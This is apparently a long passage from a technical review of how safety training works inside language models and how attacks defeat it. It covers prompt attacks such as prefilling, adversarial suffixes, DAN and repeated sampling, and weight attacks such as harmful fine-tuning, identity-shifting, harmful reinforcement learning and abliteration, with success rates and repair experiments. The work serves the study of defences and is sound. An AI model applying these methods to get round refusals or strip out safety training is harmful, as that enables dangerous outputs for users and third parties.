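| Unsafe, with a prompt attack | (3, 0.1) | (3.1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | Answers |

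The trained models behaved much like this in their last two layers, where Jain and colleagues focused their analysis. Activations from unsafe requests had large components along the few input directions to which ΔW responded most, while activations from safe requests had almost no component along them. The outputs of ΔW lay mostly in the left null space.

That second result is less striking than it sounds because the matrix turns 192 numbers into 768. The outputs of W_before therefore span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, and even a random direction would have a projection of about 0.87 on the left null space, where the maximum is 1. The comparison with a model trained further on ordinary instructions is more informative, because that model's changes were less aligned with the left null space. The pattern also held in the next matrix, which narrows the 768 numbers back to 192 and leaves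 far less unused space.

As a result, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters of activations in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised training did. After DPO, a single direction accounted for 62% of the variance within the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% in the safe one. This resembles the single refusal direction in chat models, but that direction describes how unsafe activations differ from safe ones, not from one another.

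### Attacks that barely activate ΔW

Jain and colleagues modelled four kinds of prompt attack:

- Mixed tasks: one task token is safe and the other unsafe, like asking for both the history of a bomb and its design.
- Mixed text: the text grows from a common ancestor of the safe and unsafe symbols, like asking for the design of a bicycle and a bomb.
- Unfamiliar task: one task token never appeared in safety training, although it has the same substitution table as one that did. This resembles translating a request into a language that the safety data did not cover.
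- Optimised vectors: one to ten vectors, found by gradient descent, follow the text. They are a continuous version of an adversarial suffix.

The table shows how accurately the models produced the forbidden answer, counted token by token, after safety training at the higher learning rate.

| Safety training | No attack | Mixed tasks | Mixed text | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
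| DPO | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Supervised | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |

Under DPO, the strongest of these attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time and the weakest 31.5%. The supervised model's 51.6% in the first column cannot come from the same freely written answers, because that model scored 99.8% for null tokens on the same kind of request. The scoring may have supplied the correct earlier tokens before testing each new one, which would help the model comply much as prefilling does. It is therefore safer to compare each attack with the first column. Under DPO, mixed tasks added about 20 percentage points and mixed text about 85.

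For the successful attacks, Jain and colleagues measured how much closer each activation was to the average safe activation than to the average unsafe one:

τ = (distance to the unsafe average) − (distance to the safe average).

Safe requests have a positive τ and plain unsafe requests have a negative one. The attacks moved τ towards the safe values, and stronger attacks moved it further. With mixed text, the projections on ΔW's main input directions were essentially the same as for safe requests. Each additional optimised vector brought the activations closer to the safe cluster.

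This supports the explanation in the third row of the earlier example, in which the attack changes a, so ΔW a stays small and the model never writes the refusal signal. But Jain and colleagues did not restore the missing component of a to see whether refusal returned, so the causal test is incomplete. The first three attacks also use combinations that safety training never covered. They show that ΔW generalises poorly to new inputs, which is a somewhat different failure from not recognising a disguised request.

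### Strengthening and weakening ΔW

Jain and colleagues did intervene on ΔW itself. They set the weights to

W(α) = W_before + αΔW

and varied α from 0, the model before safety training, to 1.5, where the change is half as large again as the one training produced. The safe and unsafe clusters moved further apart as α rose. Above 1, the supervised model became more resistant to the modelled jailbreaks with little loss on safe requests, but the DPO and unlearning models did not show the same improvement.

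The supervised result suggests that jailbreaks activate ΔW weakly rather than not at all, since multiplying a signal of zero would have no effect. It also gives some causal support to the idea that this weak response lets the attacks through.

Lowering α towards 0 effectively attacks the model by editing its weights directly. We learn little from setting α to 0, because that restores the earlier model. Jain and colleagues did not try negative values of α, which would reverse the change, and they did not train any model on harmful answers. So the experiment supports the claim that prompts avoid ΔW, but the claim that fine-tuning attacks cancel ΔW is an inference.

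### What carries over to Llama

To check their results on real models, Jain and colleagues wrote 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions with the same two-part structure, such as "design" paired with either "cycle" or "bomb". Safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but not in the pretrained versions. Both versions received the same instructions, so vocabulary alone can't explain the difference.

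They examined ΔW only in Llama-2, where its outputs again lay largely in the left null space. Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training but no safety training, so they subtracted the pretrained weights from the chat weights. This ΔW therefore includes the changes from instruction training, and there is no instruction-only baseline for comparison. How much of the update's output lies in the null space may also depend on the training method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that, in most weight matrices, safety updates were closer to perpendicular to the existing weights when training used LoRA, which restricts updates to a few directions, than when it changed all the weights.

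Jain and colleagues used conversations with Llama-2 70B to illustrate their attacks, but did not report activation measurements for jailbreaks on any Llama model. The evidence for the most important step of their explanation therefore comes from experiments with the artificial language.

A toy grammar is useful for showing that a mechanism is possible, because the researchers know exactly which requests are unsafe, what data the model was trained on and how safety training changed the weights. But it can't show how often deployed models work this way. In the toy model's training, unsafe combinations differ from safe ones only in requiring null tokens as output, so the model is unlikely to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A real model, by contrast, learns a great deal about bombs and burglary before anyone trains it to refuse.

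This limits which real attacks it can explain. It fits CodeAttack better than DAN, because CodeAttack's prompts looked harmless in the activations that Chua and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B, while DAN kept the harmfulness signal high and suppressed refusal. It doesn't fit prefilling at all, since prefilling leaves the activations over the prompt unchanged and ΔW responds to them as usual.

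### Avoiding, cancelling and overriding

In the example with two-component vectors, ΔW produces a signal of 5 for a plain unsafe request, which leads to a refusal. A weight attack could prevent the refusal by cancelling ΔW, for instance by adding −ΔW to the weights, so that the signal falls to zero. It could also override ΔW by leaving the signal at 5 but changing a later layer so that 5 no longer leads to a refusal.

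Avoiding and cancelling ΔW therefore share a target but not a route, while overriding it has a different target.

Both kinds of weight change are possible in small models. For an earlier paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues pretrained a model to count one letter, then fine-tuned it to count a second letter that always appeared one more time than the first in the training texts. The model kept its original counting ability and added a small adjustment, which the researchers call a wrapper. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the original behaviour. This is a form of cancelling, although the wrapper had nothing to do with safety.

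In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues give an example of overriding. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, then multiplied seven input vectors in its feed-forward layers by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its original level of 0.453, even though the changes from DPO were still in the weights. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later found that toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. This weakens Lee and colleagues' explanation of how DPO works, but they still showed that a small edit can override it.

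The evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) safety-trained Llama-2-7B and measured how much of the total weight change lay in the main directions of the safety update. This share fell after further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and larger falls tended to accompany larger losses of safety. The share would fall if fine-tuning cancelled part of the safety update, but it would also fall if fine-tuning only added changes in other directions. For example, if a safety update of length 4 lies entirely in its main directions, adding a perpendicular change of length 3 lowers the share from 1 to 0.8 without removing any of the update.

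Perin and colleagues also strengthened the update's six main directions before an attacker fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, which cut the attack success rate from 63% to 9%. The drop shows that those directions matter for safety, but not whether the attack cancels the safety signal or overrides it, because a stronger signal would make both harder. In one case, on a model with less safety training, the defence raised the success rate of identity-shifting fine-tuning from 69.3% to 81.3%.

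*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that harmful fine-tuning doesn't simply cancel the safety update. If it mainly reversed that update, the two changes should share their main directions. In five Llama and Qwen models, they overlapped more than chance predicts, but in the models' standard aligned versions the harmful update overlapped more with an update from training on mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues then mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the resulting update that lay in the safety update's main directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, while mathematical ability fell faster. If the harmful examples worked by cancelling the safety update, removing those directions should have protected safety much more selectively. Still, the method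 compares the largest components of each update, so it could miss a small but decisive one.

Other work on defences also treats harmful changes as largely separate from the safety update. *AsFT* (2025) approximates the harmful directions as those perpendicular to the alignment direction and penalises movement along them during fine-tuning. But *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that even when an update starts out perpendicular, the curvature of the fine-tuning objective can steer training back into the directions on which safety depends. An attack could therefore leave the safety update intact at first and damage it later. Weight comparisons alone can't show which effect stops the refusals, so researchers would also need to run plain harmful requests through the attacked model and check whether the internal signals that normally lead to refusal are still there.

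## Probing and repairing models whose weights were attacked

To find out what a weight attack disables, researchers can give the attacked model plain harmful requests and compare its activations with the original model's. They can also copy activations from the original model into the attacked one and see which of them restore refusals. Both methods show that weight attacks differ in their effects. Harmful fine-tuning usually weakens the signal that leads to a refusal, but the model's activations still differ between harmful and harmless requests. Identity-shifting fine-tuning and harmful reinforcement learning can make a model just as compliant while leaving much more of the refusal signal in place.

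### Three stages of a refusal

*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared harmful fine-tuning with identity-shifting fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using ten training examples for each. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5, and both attacks raised the average from about 1 to about 4.5. The paper then divided a refusal into three stages: the model recognises the request as harmful, opens its answer with a refusal, and completes the answer without giving any harmful help.

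To study the first stage, they traced how information about harm moves through the original model. They wrote 55 pairs of requests that differed only in a few harmful words. They then patched vectors from the harmful version into the harmless one and checked whether "Sorry" became more likely than "Sure". Information from the harmful words reached the formatting tokens after the request at about layer 10 and the last token of the prompt at about layer 14, and later layers turned it into a refusal.

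They then built a probe from the original model's activations at that last token and applied it to the attacked models. In the original model, the probe separated harmful and harmless requests from about layer 14 to the last layer. Its performance across layers was nearly the same in the identity-shifted model. After harmful fine-tuning, it still worked in the middle layers, but its performance dropped sharply after layer 19.

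Harmful fine-tuning also moved the activations for harmful requests much further than those for harmless ones, while identity-shifting moved both by about the same distance. Leong and colleagues conclude that identity-shifting moves activations at right angles to the harm direction. Equal distances don't establish this, because moving every activation the same amount along the harm direction would also preserve the gap between the two groups. The equal distances are still consistent with the probe result, in which that gap survived.

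For the second stage, they measured how the attacks changed the scores of the most common first tokens of an answer. The model converts these scores into probabilities.

| First token | Harmful fine-tuning | Identity-shifting fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| "Unfortunately" | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| "Here" | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| "The" | +2.2 | +2.1 |

Harmful fine-tuning lowered the scores of eleven tokens by an average of 7.0, and identity-shifting lowered the scores of eight tokens by an average of 3.9. Most of these tokens are typical of refusals. Harmful fine-tuning also suppressed all eight of the tokens that identity-shifting did, by an average of 8.0. Probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, so compared with a token whose score stays the same, a drop of 3.9 makes a token about 50 times less likely and a drop of 7.0 about 1,100 times. The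 attacks raised the scores of compliant openings by similar amounts, 4.1 and 3.9 on average.

Leong and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layers responsible. Under both attacks, the last feed-forward network and the attention blocks above layer 23 pushed strongly enough towards compliant words to outweigh the refusal signal from earlier layers. Only harmful fine-tuning also reduced the feed-forward networks' support for refusal words in roughly layers 18 to 23, about where the probe began to fail. Leong and colleagues infer that harmful fine-tuning breaks the refusal signal in these networks. They did not test this by intervention, and the networks might support refusal words less because the vectors reaching them have already changed.

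In the third stage, they forced the attacked models to begin with a refusal by having them continue refusals written by the original model and cut to different lengths. Even a 50-token opening reduced unsafe answers by only about half compared with no forced opening. The identity-shifted model was the worse of the two at completing a refusal. Adding Llama 2's standard safety instructions to the prompt helped only a little.

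This experiment reverses prefilling attacks by starting the model's answer with a refusal. If the weight attacks had changed only the model's choice of opening words, a long refusal opening should have repaired nearly all the answers, but it did not. So both attacks also change how the model continues after a fixed opening, which a prefilled "Sure, here is" does not do.

### Harm recognition or refusal

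Leong and colleagues describe the drop after layer 19 as damage to harm recognition. But their probe is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the prompt, and Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction r the same way. The drop may therefore reflect a loss of the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Distinguishing these explanations requires measurements at both the end of the request and the end of the prompt, the two positions Zhao and colleagues compared.

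Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made these measurements on models fine-tuned on harmless data, which can weaken refusals as a side effect. They fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on data such as general instructions, code and mathematics problems, producing 138 models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

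The probes were trained on the original models and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. The table gives the median separation between harmful and harmless requests, as a share of the separation in the original model.

| Measurement | Position | Models with weakened refusal | Models that kept refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | End of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harmfulness direction | End of request | 1.01 | 1.01 |
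| Trained probe | End of prompt | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refusal direction r | End of prompt | 0.43 | 0.88 |

At the end of the request, harmful and harmless requests remained separate even in a model that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which did not move. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer moved furthest. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the answered requests had a median position of 0.39 at the end of the prompt, and the refused ones 0.62. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

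Some of the loss of separation at the end of the prompt is unrelated to safety, since a control probe for request length also fell there, to 0.58 of its original separation in the models with weakened refusal. The near-perfect results at the end of the request depend partly on the datasets. With harmful and harmless requests from other sources, those models kept 0.84 of the original separation at the end of the request and 0.46 at the end of the prompt. The two positions therefore still differ, but Cao and colleagues did not test whether the change at the end of the prompt causes the models to comply.

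Harmful fine-tuning seems to have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues note that when Zhao and colleagues trained models on harmful requests with compliant answers, the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction barely changed. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on up to 100 harmful examples and applied the original models' probes at the end of the prompt. After 100 examples, a randomly chosen harmful request still scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, layer and training run.

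Fine-tuning shifted the scores without changing their order, so the original cut-off often failed to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose harmful requests originally score between 5 and 7, harmless ones score between 0 and 2, and the cut-off is 3.5. If fine-tuning lowers the harmful scores to between 2.5 and 3.4, they still rank above the harmless scores but now fall below the cut-off. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the original cut-off classified at most 60% of requests correctly in 49 of 72 measurements, where guessing would get 50%.

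Models mostly learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones during pretraining, so it is not surprising that the distinction survives a brief attack on safety training. When Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three base models, the probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% for the chat versions. A classifier given only the words of the requests did so 83% to 85% of the time.

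So the drop that Leong and colleagues found probably reflects a loss of the refusal signal more than of harm recognition. Identity-shifting fine-tuning is then the more unusual attack, because the model complies even though the separation along r is intact. It resembles the fine-tuning row in the invented example with four attacks, where the projection on r stays at 6 but later layers no longer turn it into a refusal.

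### Where the original activations restore refusal

Lee and colleagues ran the original and attacked models side by side on the same text to test which of the lost signals a model needs to refuse. At one chosen layer, they replaced the attacked model's entire residual stream with the original model's, repeating this for every new token of the answer. The layers above kept their attacked weights. If the model then refused, those weights could still turn the original activations into a refusal.

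In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations at layer 12 had almost no effect, leaving refusal rates at 0% to 5%. Replacing them at layer 15 raised the rates to between 77% and 91%, close to the original model's rate of at least 92%. Activations copied from a harmless request did not restore refusals, so disruption from patching doesn't explain the increase.

The changes above layer 15 were therefore not enough to stop refusal by themselves, although they may have added to damage from earlier layers. This result counts against a simple version of overriding, in which an intact refusal signal reaches the fine-tuned upper layers but has no effect there. Damage in earlier layers could also explain why the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 of Llama 2 contribute less to refusal words, although no one has run the same patching experiment on that model.

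Lee and colleagues then repeated the attack with layers 0 to 17 frozen. The attack still reduced refusals to 1% or less, and a safety classifier rated about nine in ten answers unsafe. But refusal now returned only when the original activations replaced the attacked ones at layer 27 or 28. In another variant, changing only the first four layers cut refusal rates to 32% or less in all six models.

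The same harmful training data can therefore disable refusal in the middle layers or near the output, depending on which weights are free to change. When all the weights can change, the depth still depends on the amount of training. In a separate set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, patching at about layer 12 was enough after five harmful examples, but after 100 it had to be at about layer 17 on average. A prompt attack might disable refusal in the same place as one fine-tuning run but not another, even if both runs started from the same model.

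### Three weight attacks compared

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared harmful fine-tuning, harmful reinforcement learning and abliteration on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both used 64 harmful requests. All three attacks brought the models close to the maximum score of 5 on the main harmfulness test.

They first asked the attacked models to judge harmful requests without answering them. The models rated how far each request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it asked for. The models attacked with reinforcement learning gave about the same ratings as the originals, even for requests they would answer when asked directly. The ratings collapsed after harmful fine-tuning. Abliteration had little effect on Llama's ratings and a moderate effect on Qwen's.

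Next, they told the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it. The table shows how this changed the harmfulness of the models' answers to AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions.

| Attack | Qwen, direct request | Qwen, after reflection | Llama, direct request | Llama, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.70 |
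| Harmful fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection helps greatly after reinforcement learning and hardly at all after fine-tuning. Their results support this for Qwen but not for Llama, where reflection lowered the score by 2.4 points for the fine-tuned model and 2.3 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Reflection also made abliterated models less harmful, more so on Llama than on Qwen.

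We can still learn something about reinforcement learning from the Qwen result. A change in the prompt completely restored refusals, so the attack had changed when the model refuses without removing the weights' ability to produce refusals.

Kabir and Tiganj also compared the models' activations as a whole. They used centred kernel alignment and representational similarity analysis, which measure how similarly two models arrange the same prompts. Models attacked with reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals and differed mainly in later layers. The fine-tuned models differed most, and they did so throughout the network. The effect of abliteration was closer to that of reinforcement learning on Qwen, but on Llama it changed the arrangement starting in much earlier layers.

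These measures describe the whole arrangement of activations, so they can miss a small change that strongly affects refusal. Kabir and Tiganj therefore measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the original model's refusal direction. Reinforcement learning preserved much more of this gap than fine-tuning did, and abliteration nearly eliminated it.

They then tried to repair each model by restoring its projection on r:

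h′ = h + λ(r·h_original − r·h)r.

Here h is the attacked model's activation and h_original is the original model's for the same prompt. Setting λ to 1 restores the original projection onto r and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged, while a larger λ overshoots. The experiments covered different layers and strengths, with random directions as controls. In both model families, the repair worked well after abliteration, partly after reinforcement learning and essentially not at all after fine-tuning.

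We would expect the success with abliteration from the invented example with four attacks, so it is mainly a check that the method can work.

The partial repair after reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because a large λ can make the refusal signal stronger than it was in the original model. Suppose the original model has a projection of 6 and the attacked one has 5 (invented numbers). With λ = 1 the repair adds 1 and restores the original projection, but with λ = 3 it adds 3 and raises the projection to 8. Any refusals gained by overshooting don't show that the attack worked by removing the signal. A better explanation is that reinforcement learning made the model less responsive to r or gave it a stronger push towards compliance.

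Some evidence of a general push towards compliance comes from requests that are not harmful. Kabir and Tiganj asked the models about things that do not exist and counted how often they invented an answer. Reinforcement learning raised this rate from 16% to 97% on Llama and from 61% to 99% on Qwen. The fine-tuned models invented answers about as often, but abliteration left Llama at 12.5%. Another 50 training steps, which rewarded the reinforcement-learning models for admitting what they could not do, cut the rates to 2% on Llama and 79% on Qwen. Harmful compliance fell only from 81% to 76% on Llama, and by less than one percentage point on Qwen, where it stayed at about 74%. So even if a general push towards compliance helped to create the harmful behaviour, reducing it did not restore refusal of harmful requests.

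### Heavy training as an alternative explanation

Kabir and Tiganj describe the damage from harmful fine-tuning as broad, distributed and hard to repair. But their fine-tuned models also lost many ordinary abilities, which the other attacks mostly preserved.

| Test | Model | Original | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 |
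| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen | 85.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 71.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Llama | 68.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 0.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Qwen | 68.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Llama | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |

The fine-tuned Llama could do almost nothing else that the researchers tested, so its activations would probably differ greatly from the original model's whatever had happened to refusal. Qwen kept most of its ability in mathematics and programming, but both models became much worse at following instructions. The self-ratings required them to reply with only a label from a list. A model that can no longer do this will fail the test even if it still represents the request as harmful, and the probing results above make it quite likely that these models do.

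The attacks were also not equally harmful on every test. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama complied with 46% after fine-tuning, 81% after reinforcement learning and 78% after abliteration. The fine-tuned model's low score after reflection could also be partly due to damage, since a confused answer may offer little harmful help.

Kabir and Tiganj used a learning rate a hundred times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that the greater damage from fine-tuning may partly reflect how they trained the models. When they stopped fine-tuning earlier, the models complied noticeably less, and when they continued, the models lost more of their abilities. They also trained each model only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

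Lee and colleagues provide a more direct test of the effect of heavy training. Any change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps one input direction v to one output direction u, with strength σ. Lee and colleagues deleted the two largest pieces of the attacker's update from each changed matrix. In four models attacked with short training runs that modified only the attention blocks, this restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100%. Deleting two random pieces never raised refusal rates above 26%, but the random pieces were also smaller, so the comparison does not separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

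On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate when the attacker had trained for three passes through the data, but only 35% after eight. When the attack also modified the feed-forward networks, the repair recovered 74%. An attack designed to spread its changes over many pieces defeated the repair completely. Whether harmful fine-tuning is hard to repair therefore depends on how long the attacker trains, which weights change and how concentrated the changes are.

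Heavy training cannot fully explain the failure to repair fine-tuned models through r. Lee and colleagues also tried writing the original refusal direction back into Llama-3.1-8B's damaged layers. This restored little refusal, although replacing all the activations at one layer worked. A repair using a single direction taken from that full replacement also restored little refusal on Llama and Yi-1.5-9B, but could match the full replacement on OLMo-2-13B. These results come from only four runs, but they suggest that in some models harmful fine-tuning disables more than r, while in others most of the damage may lie along a single direction.

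Training may also move the refusal direction, so that restoring the old one no longer helps. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) measured the cosine between the original r and the current one during ordinary instruction training. The direction drifted in all the models tested, fastest early in training and strongly in the deeper layers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that refusal directions computed before post-training work poorly on the post-trained models.

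Cao and colleagues found signs that the signal had partly moved and partly been lost. When they trained new probes on the models whose refusals had weakened, the separation at the end of the prompt was 0.67 of the original, compared with 0.38 for the old probes, so some of the apparent loss came from the signal moving. The same check on harmfully fine-tuned models would make the repair experiments much easier to interpret. Researchers could recompute r in each attacked model and restore the gap along the new direction, starting with versions saved early in training, before general abilities decline.

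### Comparison with prompt attacks on the same models

Neither Leong and colleagues nor Kabir and Tiganj measured adversarial suffixes or role-play prompts, so their results alone can't show whether prompt attacks disable the same signals. Zhao and colleagues applied their distinction between harmfulness and refusal to both kinds of attack. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of that work, some jailbreak prompts suppressed refusal without lowering the harmfulness signal, and harmful fine-tuning barely changed that signal either. On these two measures, at least some prompt attacks and weight attacks look alike.

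Results on Llama-3.1-8B are similar. Chua and colleagues found that DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with small adapters, and the models whose refusals weakened kept all of the separation at the end of the request but only about 30% at the end of the prompt. PAIR and CodeAttack do not fit this pattern because they lowered the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning may therefore affect the same signal as DAN, but probably not the same one as PAIR.

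This match is limited evidence, because the fine-tuning data was harmless and the two groups used different probes and layers. Even if both attacks had the same target, that would not mean they disable refusal in the same way, because fine-tuning weakens the refusal signal on the plain request and the DAN prompt does not.

Fine-tuning and prompt attacks can also be compared in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where Leong and colleagues examined layers after fine-tuning and He and colleagues measured attention heads under prompt attacks. GCG and PAIR, two prompt attacks, left the main refusal head in layer 21 at full strength but activated an agreement head in layer 26. Identity-shifting fine-tuning looks similar, since it preserved the refusal signal in the middle layers while attention blocks above layer 23 pushed towards compliant words. DeepInception, another prompt attack, almost silenced the refusal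 head and activated the agreement head. This is closer to harmful fine-tuning, which weakened support for refusal in the middle layers and strengthened the push towards compliance above them.

If these parallels are real, identity-shifting and GCG both overpower a refusal signal that is still present, so identity-shifting has more in common with GCG than with harmful fine-tuning. Whether an attack changes the prompt or the weights would then not be the important distinction. But one group measured individual heads and the other whole layers, so different parts of the model may be responsible. Testing this would require disabling the agreement head in layer 26 under GCG and in the identity-shifted model. If both attacks depend on that head, refusals should return in both cases.

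## Token-by-token measurements of prefilling and fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that suffix attacks, prefilling and fine-tuning attacks have a common cause, which they called shallow alignment. In their account, safety training protects little more than the opening words of an answer, so once an attack changes those words, the model goes on to comply. This is the strongest case for a single explanation, and most of the measurements behind it have held up. But those measurements describe the model's output, and attacks that change the output in the same way can still work differently inside the model.

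### Where safety training changes the answer

Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of aligned and base models at each position in an answer, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the k-th token it is

D_k = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over every possible token v,

where p(v) is the aligned model's probability for v, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and q(v) is the base model's. If the two models agree, D_k is zero.

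As an invented example, suppose the first token can only be "I" or "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the base model gives them 0.30 and 0.70, so D₁ is about 1.09. If the tenth token also has two options, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 under the aligned model and 0.50 each under the base model, D₁₀ is only about 0.005.

Qi and colleagues paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured D_k along those answers. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher on the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5.

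KL divergence measures every difference between two models, including style. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues in which aligned and base models also converged over the course of ordinary answers unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues found that most of the tokens the base model favours more than the aligned one were punctuation, formatting and common words. The curve therefore shows where alignment training changed the model most but not how much of the change concerns safety, so experiments that force the opening words are more informative.

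### Forcing the first words

Prefilling works because each token of an answer depends on all the text before it. For a harmful answer h with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on,

P(h | request) = P(h₁ | request) × P(h₂, h₃, … | request, h₁).

Safety training can make the left side tiny by reducing only the first factor. If that factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.0009. An attacker who supplies h₁ removes the first factor, which leaves a probability of 0.9.

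Prefilling can also make a model refuse. Qi and colleagues gave harmful instructions to base models, which have had no safety training, and prefilled the start of a refusal. The table shows the share of instructions that still produced a harmful answer.

| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
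| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When their responses began with the most effective refusal opening, the base models looked almost as safe as the aligned ones. A base model is trained on ordinary text that contains many refusals, so it can complete one that has already begun. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making refusal openings likely.

In the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat, prefilling raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42.1% with five harmful tokens and 51.5% with ten. The rate then levelled off, reaching 56.1% with 20 tokens and 57.0% with 40. So the first few tokens matter most, but even with 40, 43% of answers fell short of the judge's highest harmfulness score. Some protection must remain later in the answer, at least in this model.

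Newer models are often more vulnerable to prefilling. In Bach and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 23.0% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 96.1% on Qwen3-8B. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that 25 prefilled tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, resisted longer prefills but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

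Shallow alignment also explains why suffix searches succeed even though they usually target only a short agreeable opening, which is easy to optimise for. If the model tends to continue whatever it has started, the search only needs to raise the first factor in the equation.

Random sampling can have the same effect without any change to the prompt or the weights. Qi and colleagues sampled many answers to each request from Llama-2-7B-Chat under different sampling settings and kept the most harmful one. This succeeded on 54.9% of their main set of instructions and 84.3% of another set. A refusal that depends on a few likely opening tokens will sometimes fail by chance, so an attacker can keep sampling until it does.

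### The first steps of fine-tuning

Prefilling supplies the opening words of an answer, but a fine-tuned model has to produce them itself, so fine-tuning must change the probabilities that prefilling bypasses. For each token of a training answer, supervised fine-tuning minimises the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. The gradient of this loss with respect to the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) has size 1 − p.

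Suppose a harmful training answer begins with "Step", and the aligned model gives that token a probability of 0.001. Its loss is 6.9 and its gradient is 0.999. After "Step", the next token may have a probability of 0.9, so its loss and gradient are both about 0.1. Most of the gradient therefore comes from the start of the answer.

Qi and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Losses and gradients were largest on the first few answer tokens, and within a few steps the model had also diverged most from its original version on those tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each step used up to 64 examples, so six steps passed through the data at most four times.

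Harmless training data produced a similar pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in many datasets start directly with the content. These direct openings are unlikely under the model, so they cause large gradients. After ten steps on a summarisation dataset, the attack success rate was 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. On a dataset of database queries, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

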